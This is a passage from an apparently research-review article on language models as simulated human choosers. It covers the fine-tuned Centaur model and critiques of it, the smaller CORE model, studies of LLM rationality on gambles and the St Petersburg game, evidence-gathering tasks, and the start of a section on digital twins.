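The starting point was Llama 3.1 70B, an open language model from Meta with about 70 billion adjustable numbers, or weights. Binz and colleagues left all of these as they were and added small sets of new weights, called adapters. A layer of the model normally multiplies its input $X$ by a table of weights $W$. The adapter adds a second route through two much thinner tables:

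$$Y = XW + \alpha X L_1 L_2$$

If $W$ has 8,192 rows and 8,192 columns, it contains about 67 million numbers. In Centaur, $L_1$ has 8 columns and $L_2$ has 8 rows, so together they contain about 131,000. Across the whole model, the adapters have 0.15% as many weights as the original model.

Training adjusted the adapters to lower the negative log-likelihood of the key presses, excluding the rest of the text, such as instructions and feedback. One pass through the data took about five days on a single processor. The team found that longer training led to overfitting, where a model learns quirks of its training data that do not apply to new data.

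At every step of this training, Centaur's input contained the person's real earlier choices, never choices Centaur had generated itself.

### The tests in the Nature paper

The main tests used the average negative log-likelihood, for which lower is better:

| Test | Centaur | Llama without fine-tuning | Specialised model |
|---|---|---|---|
| New people, familiar experiments | 0.44 | 0.58 | 0.56 |
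| Familiar task, new cover story | 0.51 | 0.63 | 0.61 |
| Slot machines with a third option | 0.42 | 0.62 | 0.98 |
| Logical reasoning | 1.65 | 1.92 | none |

For the first test, the team held back a tenth of the participants in each experiment. They compared Centaur with 14 established models, including a version of prospect theory, each applied to the experiments it suited. Centaur predicted the held-back participants' choices better in all but one experiment. Its score of 0.44 means it typically gave a probability of about 64% to the choice the person made ($e^{-0.44} \approx 0.64$), against 57% for the established models.

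However, the specialised models were at a disadvantage. As Namazova and colleagues note, each used the same settings for everybody, whereas researchers usually fit such models to each person. Centaur could adapt to the person as the document went on.

On the gambles in Choices13k, Centaur beat the estimated noise ceiling by also using the person's other answers. When the team made it predict each answer separately, it only matched the specialised models, at roughly half the estimated ceiling. So its advantage came from the surrounding choices, and there is no sign that it had a better account of how people weigh risks. That is a little surprising after CPC18, where no entrant used people's past choices to beat the average. Some of the useful patterns may lie in the order of key presses rather than in people's tastes.

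The new cover story replaced the spaceships in Psych-101's two-step task with magic carpets. In the spaceship version, a player picks one of two ships, each of which usually flies to its own planet but sometimes goes to the other. On the planet, the player picks an alien, who may hand over treasure. The task separates two ways of learning. Suppose a ship goes to its less usual planet and the player finds treasure there. A player who repeats whatever led to treasure will take the same ship again, but one who plans will take the other ship, because it usually goes to that planet.

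The third test changed the structure of a task by using a slot-machine game with three options, called Maggie's farm. Psych-101 had games of this kind with two options and with more than three, but none with exactly three. Centaur did well, though the specialised model it was compared with was weak. That model kept its settings from a two-option game, and its score of 0.98 is not much better than the 1.10 that comes from guessing among three options.

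The logical reasoning problems came from a law school admission test, and Psych-101 had nothing like them. Fine-tuning helped here too, but it only raised the probability given to a typical response from about 15% to 19%. The team also tested the models on six other kinds of experiment missing from the training data, including moral dilemmas and economic games. Centaur scored better than Llama on all six, although the difference on one, a long sequence of decisions, could easily be due to chance.

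Finally, they ran Centaur as a simulator in three tasks, feeding its own choices back to it. In the horizon task, people learn a little about two slot machines and then get either one free choice or six. Exploring the less familiar machine is more worthwhile with six choices, because players can use what they learn. Centaur earned 54.12 points on average, compared with 52.78 for people, and explored uncertain options about as much as they did. In the two-step task, its simulated players included repeaters, planners and mixtures of the two, as the real players did. In a game about guessing others' moves, Centaur predicted people's moves correctly 64% of the time, but an artificial player's only 35% of the time. Human participants had also found the artificial player harder to predict.

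### Predicting choices without the task

A model could score well on most of these tests without using much information about the task. If somebody has pressed J eleven times in a row, J is a good guess for the twelfth press, whatever the experiment is about. Xie and Zhu (2025) argue in *Centaur May Have Learned a Shortcut that Explains Away Psychological Tasks* that much of Centaur's advantage comes from such patterns. They found that Centaur could beat specialised models even when they gave it no task. In other tasks, it fell behind when they removed the history of choices.

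Liu and Ding (2025), in *Can Centaur truly simulate human cognition?*, took the four tasks on which Centaur had done best and changed the text in three ways:

- They removed the instructions but kept the record of what happened. Centaur still beat the specialised models on all four tasks.
- They removed everything except the choices. It still beat them on two of the four.
- They replaced the instructions with an order to output J every time, whatever else the text contained. It kept predicting the person's real choices, and again beat the specialised models on all four.

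Liu and Ding conclude that Centaur does not really understand instructions and relies on superficial statistical cues. But Centaur predicted best with the original text on every task, so it must have used some of the information they removed.

The result of the order to output J is weaker evidence than it looks, because the text that followed still showed a person pressing other keys. Anyone guessing that person's next choice would soon conclude that the person was ignoring the order, and would ignore it too. Centaur's training also rewarded only accurate prediction, not obedience. Still, the result should worry researchers who want to use Centaur to try out an experiment. They often change one sentence of the instructions to see how it affects people's choices, and a simulated participant has no earlier human choices that could reveal the effect.

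Chris Burr of the Alan Turing Institute, who took no part in either study, told Live Science that Liu and Ding had not refuted the broader programme, since they tested only four tasks. But he said they had shifted the burden of proof.

Oh and Gobet then ran a broader test. They fine-tuned smaller language models on Psych-101 by much the same recipe and stripped the text in stages across 27 experiments. For each version, they measured how much of the model's improvement over guessing remained:

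$$R = \frac{\ln k - \text{NLL}_{\text{stripped}}}{\ln k - \text{NLL}_{\text{full}}}$$

Here NLL is the average negative log-likelihood and $k$ is the number of options, so $\ln k$ is the score for guessing. With two options, guessing scores 0.69. If a model scores 0.44 with the full text and 0.48 without the instructions, it has kept about 84% of its improvement. That was also the average result for removing instructions:

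| What the model received | Improvement kept |
|---|---|
| The full text | 1.00 |
| Everything except the instructions | 0.84 |
| Vague phrases such as "some points" in place of what people saw and were told | −0.12 |
| Only the choices and a list of the available keys | −0.26 |

The instructions matter fairly little, as Liu and Ding had found, but the models did worse than guessing without the details of each trial. Past choices were enough in the two step-by-step tasks that Xie and Zhu had examined, but not in the average experiment.

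These figures probably exaggerate how much the models depend on the details. The models had trained only on full texts, and a score below chance suggests that the unfamiliar wording disrupted their predictions. Training a separate model on the stripped texts would show how much the choices alone can predict. The models tested were also Oh and Gobet's own, with up to 14 billion weights, rather than Centaur.

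In a further check, the researchers shuffled the order of earlier trials. This hardly affected predictions in the odd-one-out task, where order carries no information. It did affect them in a task where people chose between money now and money later, because each offer depended on the previous answer. A model that had learned something about the tasks should behave this way, though the check covered only two experiments.

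### Good prediction with poor simulation

Even a model that uses the right information can fail as a simulated participant. Namazova and colleagues give the example of a rule that repeats the last choice. It predicts people well when the odds of two slot machines swap, but it never changes machine when it generates its own choices.

A softer version of the rule repeats the last choice with a probability of 98/99 and otherwise switches. It would earn an excellent score for predicting someone who changes machine once in 100 pulls:

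$$-\tfrac{98}{99}\ln\tfrac{98}{99} - \tfrac{1}{99}\ln\tfrac{1}{99} \approx 0.056$$

The rule would be useless for simulating a crowd. About 37% of the simulated people would never change machine, and the others would be as likely to change before the odds swapped as after, because the rule does not depend on rewards.

Namazova and colleagues checked whether Centaur has the same weakness, using three tasks:

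| Task | Predicting choices | Simulating a participant |
|---|---|---|
| Slot machines whose odds swap halfway | Better than Llama | Weak and erratic switching, with Llama more realistic |
| Horizon task | About as good as a specialised model | No effect of having more choices to come |
| Wisconsin card sorting | Worse than a specialised model | Far more errors than people make |

Some simulated participants stayed with the losing machine to the end after the odds swapped, and others seemed to choose at random throughout. In the card-sorting test, people must work out from feedback whether to sort by colour, shape or number, and notice when the rule changes. Centaur often kept using the old rule, and it also abandoned correct ones. Its training data included the horizon task and a game much like the one with swapping odds, but not card sorting.

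The evidence is uneven. In the game with swapping odds, the choices Centaur had to predict came from a simple learning formula, not from people. On the horizon task, the two teams measured different things, which is why their results seem to conflict. In the Nature paper, Binz and colleagues compared points earned and the overall amount of exploring. Namazova and colleagues checked whether exploring increased when more choices remained, which is what the task is designed to measure. A simulator can roughly match the points and overall exploring but miss that increase. The increase matters more to someone planning a new experiment, because they run the simulation to see whether changing the conditions changes behaviour.

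### Does predicting behaviour explain it?

Many of Centaur's critics object more to calling it a model of cognition than to its scores. Orr and colleagues praise Psych-101 and the collaboration behind it, but argue that Centaur leads towards a unified model of behaviour without cognition. Their standard comes from the psychologist Allen Newell, who wanted a single theory of the mind built from definite mechanisms. Programs such as ACT-R and Soar follow his approach, with explicit rules for how memory, learning and action work.

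Such a theory rules out some patterns of behaviour. Orr and colleagues point out that no serious theory allows memories to become easier to recall as time passes, but Centaur could learn to reproduce data like that as readily as real data. According to Science (2025), other critics objected that Centaur could exceed human limits by recalling far too many digits and giving superhuman reaction times.

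*Zenons Demon and the Denial of Domain-Generality for Transformer-Based Computational Models* (2026) questions whether Centaur is general at all. It argues that Centaur has only one task, completing stories about somebody in an experiment, even though the stories differ. That seems right as a description of the program, but it doesn't reduce the range of behaviour the program can predict.

Da Pelo, Donvito and colleagues (2026), in *Taming the Centaur(s) with LAPITHS*, try to put a number on the gap between behaviour and mechanism. They describe an "ascription fallacy", in which someone sees a machine produce human-like output and concludes that it works as a human does. LAPITHS, their framework, gives Centaur 0.17 for mechanism, 0.37 for generality and 0.96 for matching human behaviour in the two-step task. Mechanism counts for half of the total:

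$$0.5 \times 0.17 + 0.25 \times 0.37 + 0.25 \times 0.96 \approx 0.42$$

The score for mechanism is low because Centaur met only one of the authors' four conditions, keeping the first choice in memory until the reward arrives. It had no human-like limit on that memory, did not adjust itself after each reward, and had no explicit procedure for planning. The total depends heavily on what they chose to value. For instance, half of the generality score is for senses and movement, where a text model must get zero. When they varied the weights by 30%, the total ranged from 0.32 to 0.51. The total summarises their position clearly but would not persuade someone who disagreed with it.

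They also tried to show that Centaur's accuracy is easy to match. General-purpose language models with access to a file about the two-step task scored between 0.54 and 0.58, close to Centaur's 0.51. However, the file listed which aliens would hand over treasure on each trial, which the human players could not know. When Da Pelo and colleagues removed this information, the two models they retested scored 0.67 and 0.69, about the same as tossing a coin. So the experiment does little to show this. Their philosophical point does not depend on the experiment, though, because two systems can produce the same behaviour in different ways.

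Binz and colleagues also found that Centaur's internal activity predicted brain scans of people doing the two-step task better than Llama's did. This shows that fine-tuning added information related to brain activity, but not that Centaur and the brain process that information in the same way.

In the Nature paper, Binz and colleagues call a unified theory the next step and give an example of how an opaque model could help to build one. In the example experiment, people chose between two products after seeing ratings from four experts, some more reliable than others. The team prompted DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model (a language model that writes out its reasoning at length before it answers), to explain the choices. Its proposed explanation was that people pick the product with more positive ratings and follow the most reliable expert when the ratings are tied.

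This rule fitted better than the three strategies in the original study but much worse than Centaur, scoring 181.7 against Centaur's 72.5 on a measure where lower is better. The researchers then looked at choices that Centaur predicted well and the rule did not. People had picked the product with fewer positive ratings in these cases because a more reliable expert liked it. So the researchers replaced the strict rule with a weighted mixture of counting ratings and trusting the better experts. The new formula is easy to read and fitted as well as Centaur, with a score of 71.7.

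This is a good answer to the charge that prediction is useless for explanation. Using Centaur, the researchers could see that their first explanation was incomplete and where to look for what it missed, although Centaur did not supply the explanation itself. But this is only one small experiment, and the method would mislead if Centaur's accuracy came from key-press habits unrelated to the products.

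### A smaller model with a memory

Binz and his colleagues have since built a larger data set, Psych-201, with 25,906,599 responses from 208,021 people. They describe it in *Post-training makes large language models less human-like* (2026), whose title gives the main finding. Post-training is the stage in which developers turn a text predictor into a helpful assistant.

In October 2026, Binz and Schulz (2026), in *A small cognitive core explains human behavior at scale*, used part of Psych-201 to train a very different model, called CORE. They do not present it as a reply to the critics, but it bears on several of their objections. CORE has 452,608 adjustable numbers, about one for every 150,000 in Llama. It has no general training on language and consists of six layers of memory, built on long-standing ideas in psychology. As it reads a session, each memory $H$ changes according to

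$$H_t = H_{t-1}\,\mathrm{diag}(\alpha_t) + \mathrm{diag}(\beta_t)\,(x_t - \hat{x}_t)\,k_t^{\top}$$

The first part is forgetting. Each $\alpha$ lies between 0 and 1, so old memories fade. The second part is learning. The memory uses a cue, $k_t$, to predict the current input, $x_t$, then stores the difference between the input and the prediction, $\hat{x}_t$, with a strength set by $\beta_t$. If a slot machine pays out exactly as predicted, the difference is zero and nothing new is stored.

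CORE predicted new people's choices better than Centaur in 47 of 62 studies. Averaged over all the choices, CORE scored 0.44 and Centaur 0.65, where lower is better. This comparison favours CORE because it had trained on other people's sessions from the same experiments, many of which were probably new to Centaur. A fairer comparison is with a standard network of similar design, trained on the same data. That network scored 0.55, and CORE predicted better in all 62 studies.

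Binz and Schulz tested simulation far more widely than the Nature paper had. They ran CORE through 47 experiments and checked whether it reproduced the effects that the original researchers had reported. It reproduced 50 of 67, including all 11 that concerned exploration. This is the most direct answer to Namazova and colleagues, and it weakens the shortcut objection, since a model that only continued a run of key presses could not respond to differences between conditions. CORE did less well on gambles and choices between money now and later, where it reproduced 9 of 13 effects. The effects it missed include people's preference for whichever option wins more often, which BEAST captures.

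CORE partly answers the objection about mechanism. It learns from each outcome during the session, an ability that Da Pelo and colleagues had found missing in Centaur. Its memories also fade by design, so a single layer could not easily produce the impossible memories that Orr and colleagues describe. But it has no mechanism for planning, and Binz and Schulz admit that its computations are not interpretable, even if its principles are. Training determines what counts as a cue and how fast each memory fades, and no theory yet explains the learned values.

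CORE does not resolve Liu and Ding's objection. It learned language only from transcripts of experiments, so it is even less likely than Centaur to follow an unusual instruction. It did worst on language and social judgement, where it reproduced 7 of 12 effects. For example, it missed how people's answers to moral dilemmas change with the wording. Binz and Schulz think this is because these tasks draw on what people learn outside the laboratory.

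A large language model has much more of that knowledge, and Oh and Gobet's results suggest that size helps most when the experiment is new. On experiments from Psych-101, a model with 0.6 billion weights could match their 70-billion-weight reproduction of Centaur. On 18 experiments that none of their models had trained on, the larger models were clearly better, and the gains showed no sign of levelling off.

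## General-purpose language models as stand-ins for human choosers

Centaur learned from more than ten million human choices. Researchers who want simulated participants often take the simpler approach of asking an ordinary language model to decide. The model's training text contains a great deal about people, including accounts of famous psychology experiments, but its developers did not train it to reproduce participants' choices.

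### Predicting people who always do the sums

*Large Language Models Assume People are More Rational than We Really are* (Liu, Geng and colleagues, 2024) compared five then-current models with people on 9,831 gambles from Choices13k. The researchers asked the models to predict one participant's choice, to predict the share of participants choosing each option, and to make the choice themselves. The results were similar on all three tasks.

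It mattered more whether the model had to reason first. When it answered at once, its predictions were noisy, and GPT-4-Turbo sometimes seemed to ignore the probabilities altogether. When it worked through the problem step by step, it nearly always predicted that people would take the option with the higher expected value:

| Comparison | Correlation |
|---|---|
| GPT-4o's predictions and the option with the higher expected value | 0.94 |
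| People's choices and the option with the higher expected value | 0.48 |
| GPT-4o's predictions and people's choices | 0.61 |

Step-by-step reasoning raised the correlation with people's choices but increased the squared error for three of the four models tested with and without it. GPT-4-Turbo's correlation rose from 0.60 to 0.64, while its error rose from 0.137 to 0.160. The reasoning made its answers identical from one run to the next, whereas people given the same problem chose differently from one another.

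Liu and colleagues suggest that the training text is partly to blame, because editors take the mistakes out of books and articles before anyone reads them. Their second experiment points to another source. People in an older study had seen somebody choose one set of objects over others, and had to work out what that person liked. Given the same 47 choices, GPT-4o drew almost the same conclusions as those people had, with a correlation of 0.97. People interpret one another's behaviour as if it were rational, even though their own often isn't. So GPT-4o matched what people believe about choosers better than it matched the choosers. This also makes the error hard to spot by eye, since a researcher reading the simulated answers probably shares the belief. (When the team asked GPT-4o to predict the choices of monkeys, its answers were less rational and closer to those of the human participants.)

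### Reasoning models and conversational models

Developers have since released many reasoning models, which work step by step without being asked. Ge, Zhang and Vorobeychik (2026), in *Mind the (DH) Gap!*, tested whether such models choose differently from conversational models, which developers train mainly to chat and follow instructions. They gave the same gambles to 20 models, six of them partly trained versions of others, and to 360 people in the United States. There were three basic pairs:

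| Option A | Option B | Expected values |
|---|---|---|
| 33% chance of 100 | 34% chance of 96 | 33.00 and 32.64 |
| 80% chance of 5,000 | 3,500 for certain | 4,000 and 3,500 |
| 10% chance of 7 | 20% chance of 4 | 0.70 and 0.80 |

Each pair also had a version with losses. The researchers swapped the order of the options, asked for different kinds of explanation, and sometimes replaced the stated odds with a list of 20 or 100 past payoffs. That made 324 questions, and they ran each one ten times on every model.

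Among the leading models, the reasoning models GPT-5.1, DeepSeek-R1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro had correlations of 0.86 to 1 with an imaginary player who always takes the higher expected payoff, while the conversational models had correlations below 0.5. No leading model had a correlation above 0.42 with people, and the closest was Claude Haiku 4.5, a conversational model.

The conversational models had different weaknesses from people. They often changed their answer when the options swapped places, or when the same amounts became losses instead of gains. People and the reasoning models were much steadier in both cases. *Large Language Models are Near-Optimal Decision-Makers with a Non-Human Learning Behavior* (2025) had already reported a similar mismatch in another gambling task, where its models treated likely events as even likelier and unlikely ones as even less likely, the reverse of the pattern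 in prospect theory. Some of the models were more cautious than people, and others were far more inclined to gamble.

Training for mathematical reasoning seems to separate the two groups. Ge and colleagues compared open models that share a design but differ in training, such as Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and the version trained for mathematics. The mathematical versions were consistently closer to the payoff maximiser. In the Olmo family, this difference was already present after the first stage of post-training, when a model learns from worked examples.

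These results rest on three pairs of gambles. People's choices had a correlation of only 0.14 with the payoff maximiser's, compared with 0.48 in Liu's much larger set. Ge and colleagues think this is because their study used problems on which people depart most from maximising. The comparison is severe, since choosing option B in the first pair gives up only 0.36 out of 33, about 1%, yet the maximiser never picks it. The split between the two groups of models is large enough to withstand much of this uncertainty, and it persisted when the researchers reworded the prompts, but the exact correlations with people could easily change with a different set of gambles.

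The study also shows that one should read little into a fitted formula. Ge and colleagues fitted two versions of prospect theory to the choices, and both fitted about equally well but described people differently. In one, people valued money and probabilities much as the language models did and differed mainly in being less consistent, with choices between losses that looked almost random. In the other, people were extremely averse to risk. The analysis pooled all 360 people, so the apparent randomness may only reflect disagreement among them.

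### Gathering evidence and drawing conclusions

In the gambles, players see all the information they need on the screen, but many real decisions require people to gather information first. A model might be good at reasoning from evidence but poor at collecting it. In *Reasoning under uncertainty in humans and language models*, Guiomar, Torre and colleagues (2026) designed a game that measures these skills separately.

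Each of four buttons lights up red or green when pressed. One button gives red 90% of the time and the other three give it half the time. The player gets between 2 and 15 presses, then has to name the 90% button. Up to three buttons are unavailable on each turn, so the player can't always press the one they want. Only the final answer counts.

At the start, each button has a 25% chance of being the special one. Suppose the player presses A and it turns red. By Bayes' rule, the chance that A is special rises to

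$$\frac{0.9}{0.9 + 0.5 + 0.5 + 0.5} = 37.5\%$$

If it turns green, the chance falls to 0.1/1.6, or about 6%. A single green light is therefore much stronger evidence than a single red one. The best strategy is to press whichever available button is currently most likely to be special, and to name the most likely one at the end. A perfect player wins only 67.8% of the time, because the lights are sometimes misleading and some games are very short.

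Players can fall short of the perfect player's score by pressing the wrong buttons or by drawing the wrong conclusion from the evidence they collect. To separate these errors, Guiomar and colleagues calculated how often a perfect reasoner would have won with each player's evidence. The sampling loss, due to pressing the wrong buttons, is the difference between the perfect player's score and this win rate, and the inference loss, due to drawing the wrong conclusion, is the difference between this win rate and the player's actual score.

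| Player | Sampling loss (points) | Inference loss (points) | Games won |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 1.5 | 5.8 | 61% |
| GPT-5 mini, little reasoning | 7.9 | 11.4 | 49% |
| GPT-5 mini, extended reasoning | 4.1 | 1.2 | 63% |
| GPT-5, little reasoning | 7.3 | 15.6 | 45% |
| GPT-5, extended reasoning | 6.4 | 1.9 | 60% |

GPT-5 and the 46 people who played 100 games each won almost equally often. People collected nearly the best possible evidence but misjudged some of it, while GPT-5 collected worse evidence and judged it nearly perfectly. Anyone who chose GPT-5 as a stand-in for people because of its similar score would be badly misled about, say, how a doctor decides which test to order next.

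Across the eight models that played at both settings, extended reasoning cut the inference loss by an average of 10.9 points and the sampling loss by only 3.0. A shortage of thinking time doesn't explain the difference, because the open model gpt-oss-20b wrote more reasoning when choosing buttons than when giving its final answer, yet improved less at choosing buttons. Every model had a higher sampling loss than people, though for Gemini 2.5 Pro with extended reasoning the gap was small enough to be due to chance.

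The written working from one game gives an idea of what the reasoning adds. With little reasoning, gpt-oss-20b noted that button C had come up red twice and answered C, ignoring most of the 15 presses. With extended reasoning, it listed them all, found that A had been red 3 times out of 4 and C 5 times out of 7, and correctly answered A. This is careful, but it isn't Bayes' rule. Comparing the proportions of red happens to give the right answer here. It would go wrong for a button with one red light from one press and another with eight reds from nine, where the longer record is far better evidence. (Written working is also an unreliable guide to what goes on inside a model, as Guiomar and colleagues point out.)

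Centaur, which was trained on ten million human choices, also played this new game and won barely more often than a player who guesses. It did no better than comparable Llama models without that training. Centaur had to answer in a single word, without writing out any reasoning, so its score is best compared with those of other models under the same restriction. Even allowing for that restriction, its training did not lead it to play the game as people do.

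The comparison between people and models is inexact because the people pressed buttons on a screen in a live competition, while the models read a text version. The researchers also used only one set of odds, and the balance between the two losses might be different with a weaker or stronger bias towards red.

### The St Petersburg game

A model can give the same answer as a person for a different reason, and changing the question is one way to detect this. *Probing Outcome-Level Resemblance and Mechanism-Level Alignment in LLM Risk Decisions* (Huang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) applies this method to an eighteenth-century puzzle.

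In the St Petersburg game, someone tosses a fair coin until it lands heads. Heads on the first toss pays 2 dollars, on the second 4 dollars, on the third 8 dollars, and so on. How much should you pay to play? Each possible ending adds one dollar to the expected value:

$$EV = \tfrac{1}{2}\cdot 2 + \tfrac{1}{4}\cdot 4 + \tfrac{1}{8}\cdot 8 + \dots = 1 + 1 + 1 + \dots = \infty$$

A person who cared only about expected value would pay any price to play the game, but real people offer a few dollars. Daniel Bernoulli proposed that extra money is worth less to people the more they already have. If the worth of a payoff is its square root, for example, the game is worth about the same as a guaranteed $5.83.

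Huang and colleagues asked 28 models for the most they would pay to play the St. Petersburg game. Twenty-six named a finite amount, with a median of 10 dollars, which looks sensibly human. The researchers then changed the rules so that the game stops after 20 tosses and pays about a million dollars if heads has not appeared, which makes the expected value exactly 21 dollars. For Bernoulli's player, the change is worth less than one cent, because a run of 20 tails happens about once in a million games. But 26 of the 28 models now bid the mathematical limit, usually exactly 21 dollars.

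The shorter game can never pay more than the original and sometimes pays less. Half the models had offered 10 dollars or less for the original, so at least 12 of them offered more for the shorter game. Neither a payoff maximiser nor a cautious person would bid this way. A more likely explanation is that the low bid is the customary answer to a famous puzzle, while the altered version looks like an exercise with a solution.

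Other changes to the prompt gave more mixed results. When the prompt offered 100 plays and a total of 10,000 dollars, about half the models bid 100 dollars a play, committing the whole 10,000 dollars. When the prompt gave the player either 100 or 10,000 dollars, only 5 models bid moderately more when the player had more money, as Huang and colleagues expected of people. Only 4 to 6 models raised their bids steadily as the player's occupation changed from sorting farm produce to nursing to managing computer systems.

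No people took part in this study. It used earlier research to define human-like answers, and some of the definitions are doubtful. For the 20-toss game, a model counted as human-like only if it lowered its bid. A person who offered 5 dollars for both versions would have failed, though Bernoulli's theory predicts exactly that for someone who answers in whole dollars. The jump to 21 dollars doesn't depend on the definition and is the study's most convincing result. The researchers also switched off extended reasoning in most of the models, so the results mainly apply to quick answers.

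### Models from the rest of 2026

Newer models still explain their choices as payoff maximisers would. In *Do Frontier Models Seek Safety Evidence Before Acting?* (2026), four models, including Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5, chose whether to inspect safety evidence before going ahead with a task. Expected-value calculations made up at least 92% of their stated reasons for inspecting and at least 99% of those for not inspecting.

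Language models vary more in their choices than in their reasons. *Benchmarking AI risk behaviors* (2026) tested models on gambles with expected values from $10 to $10 million. Four frontier models became more cautious as the stakes rose, as people do in experiments with real money. Two smaller open models stayed close to maximising expected value throughout. The study's tentative explanation is that the frontier models reproduce a human pattern from their training data. Testing the frontier models only with small sums would give the wrong idea of how they handle large ones.

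Bini, Cong and colleagues (2026) gave several families of models a wide range of experiments originally designed to reveal human biases. Larger and more advanced models gave more human answers to questions about preferences, but often gave rational answers to questions about beliefs. When Ge and colleagues looked at size alone, they too found that larger models were generally closer to people, and also closer to the payoff maximiser. Their seemingly contradictory result on choices between gambles, which are also a matter of preference, came from comparing kinds of training. Scale and mathematical training could push a model in different directions.

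Some newer models also have quirks that are neither rational nor obviously human. In matching pennies, one player wins if two secret choices match and the other wins if they differ, so an opponent can exploit a predictable player. *Do Language Models Mix?* (2026) found that GPT-6 Luna, Gemini 3.8 Flash and Claude Haiku 5.5 picked the first-listed option in 61% to 67% of games. Order had little effect on the reasoning models in Ge's study, where one option was always better. It may matter more when models can't calculate a best choice.

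Sometimes a model's overall choices look human and only a closer test reveals a difference. Sun, Shleifer and Belinkov (2026), in *Do LLMs Choose Like Humans?*, had 12 models choose between standard and premium versions of everyday products. A mention of treating oneself, or of browsing in a specialist shop, pushed every model towards the premium version, as it does people. According to the theory they were testing, people respond this way because such settings make them care more about quality and less about price. The researchers tested ten of the models for these two changes by slightly varying prices and descriptions, and found both in only 26% of the combinations of model and setting. This test compares the models with a theory of how people choose, so its value depends on how good the theory is.

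Another difficulty is reproducing the variety in people's attitudes to risk. Sun, Min and colleagues (2026), in *Some Large Language Models Exhibit Consistent Risk Attitudes*, gave six models and 100 people tasks about flying a drone, treating patients and investing money. Five of the six models kept almost the same rank from cautious to bold across all three tasks, but the models covered a narrower range than the people did. A crowd simulated with any one of these models would probably lack both the most cautious and the boldest participants.

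It would also lack inattentive people. *Decision Models as Scalable Economic Surrogates that Capture Human Variation* (2026) used an experiment in which job seekers chose between jobs with different wages and conditions. It found that frontier "decision models", which developers adapt for tasks such as ranking customers' requests, matched people better on average than ordinary language models. As the wage gap grew, the share of decision models choosing the better-paid job rose smoothly, much as it did among people. However, the comparison used human data corrected for inattention, which neither kind of model reproduced. A forecast of how many people will take a job has to account for applicants who misread the advertisement, even though developers have good reason to train inattention out of a system that ranks customers' requests.

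### Do models recall the answer?

Teo (2026), in *Divergent Minds, Convergent Baselines*, offers a general explanation for excess rationality. People can't do all the calculations that a difficult decision requires, so they use shortcuts, and the shortcuts leave a pattern of errors. A language model has no need of shortcuts when its training text already contains the worked solution. It can recall the solution and adapt it. Teo writes this as

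$$y_{\text{human}} = y_{\text{classical}} + \delta \qquad\qquad y_{\text{model}} = y_{\text{classical}}$$

where $y_{\text{classical}}$ is the textbook answer and $\delta$ is the human departure from it. The argument concerns strategic games, such as bargaining and auctions, but the same reasoning would apply to gambles. It predicts that models will give textbook answers to textbook problems, and that on unfamiliar problems they will make errors of their own, unlike people's. Teo also claims that the human term is missing because of how language models work, so that better prompts won't supply it.

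Some of the evidence fits the idea that models answer like somebody who recognises the type of question but doesn't read it closely. The bids of exactly 21 dollars look like answers to an exercise. *Engineering Simplicity* (2026), which studied how models bid, found that frontier models write up the decision as a solved mathematics problem and sometimes give a correct derivation for the wrong set of rules.

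Other evidence suggests that models recall methods more than answers. Ge and colleagues altered the classic gambles so that models could not have memorised them, but the reasoning models still maximised. Guiomar's button game was new, and gpt-oss-20b wrote out a tally of the lights. A model that has learned to calculate expected values from thousands of textbook examples can apply the method to numbers it has never seen. Such a model would still be more rational than people, for a reason close to Teo's.

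A more serious problem with the equation for models is that models often miss the textbook answer. Teo's own survey of the literature includes an experiment with the prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each of two players does better by betraying the other, whatever the other does. The textbook answer is always to betray. GPT-3.5 cooperated 65% of the time and people only 37%, so people were closer to the textbook answer. Teo allows for cases where a model isn't capable enough to find the solution. But if every failure to match the textbook can count as a lack of ability, it is hard to say what would refute the theory. Teo proposes several tests, such as checking whether a model still departs from the textbook answer when the problem is reworded, but has not yet run them.

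### Narrowing the gap

The claim that the human pattern can't be added is easier to check, because several teams have tried to add it. Prompting alone has a small effect. When Huang and colleagues added the words "Imagine you are a human" to the altered St Petersburg games, the number of human-like results rose from 13 to 27 out of 112, but 84 results stayed in the same category. Asking a model to work out the expected value first did not generally make its bids more human. In Liu's study, giving the imaginary chooser an age, an occupation and other such details did not remove the excess rationality.

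Training on human choices improves predictions far more. Marantz and Plonsky's fine-tuned GPT-4o had a mean squared error of about 0.010 on numerical gambles from Choices13k. Liu and colleagues measured 0.164 for GPT-4o without fine-tuning, reasoning step by step, on gambles from the same collection. Taking square roots gives a typical error of about 10 percentage points with fine-tuning and 40 without it. The two teams used different test problems, but that could hardly explain so large a difference. The fine-tuned GPT-4o still works by predicting the next word, so this method does not prevent a model from reproducing human departures from textbook theory. Fine-tuning supplied examples of those departures that the ordinary version lacked.

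The improvement may not extend far beyond the kind of task in the training data, as Centaur's failure at the button game suggests. A different approach is to give the model a rule for how people think, which it could in principle apply anywhere. Cheng, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Using Cognitive Models to Improve Language Model Simulation of Human Persuasion Games*, took trials from the Old Bailey, London's central criminal court, and had models play a court that hears the evidence piece by piece. They instructed the models to update their beliefs according to equations from psychology and economics. One of these, Grether's model, adds two exponents to Bayes' rule:

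$$P(\text{guilty} \mid \text{evidence}) \propto P(\text{evidence} \mid \text{guilty})^{\beta}\, P(\text{guilty})^{\alpha}$$

When both exponents are 1, this is ordinary Bayesian reasoning. Suppose the court starts undecided and hears testimony that is four times as likely if the defendant is guilty. A Bayesian becomes 80% sure of guilt. With $\beta = 0.5$, the court treats the testimony as only twice as likely if the defendant is guilty, and becomes 67% sure. Lowering $\alpha$ makes the court give less weight to its earlier belief.

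Large models could follow such equations from a prompt, but small models could not. Reinforcement learning that rewarded the small models for staying close to the equations reduced their errors by 26.5% on settings that were not in the training data. So a model that reasons like a Bayesian by default can imitate someone who doesn't. Cheng and colleagues measured how closely the models followed the equations, not how closely they matched real jurors. A lawyer who wanted to rehearse before a simulated jury would still need to know which values of $\alpha$ and $\beta$ describe the real jurors.

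## Digital twins: predicting the answers of particular people

A digital twin stands for one real person, whereas the simulated choosers described so far have stood for people in general or, at most, for someone of a given age and occupation. The twin is a language model that receives a long record of what that person has told researchers, and then answers new questions as that person would. A company with twins of a thousand customers could test advertisements on them every day without tiring the customers with repeated surveys.

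### How to make a twin

Toubia, Gui and colleagues (2025) describe Twin-2K-500, a public data set for making twins, in *Database Report*. They recruited 2,058 Americans, who each spent almost two and a half hours answering over 500 questions. Some questions measured personality, reasoning or attitudes to money, and others came from well-known experiments on biases. To make a twin, a program writes out each question, its options and the person's answer as plain text. It puts this record into the language model's prompt and adds a new question. Every twin uses the same model with a different record.

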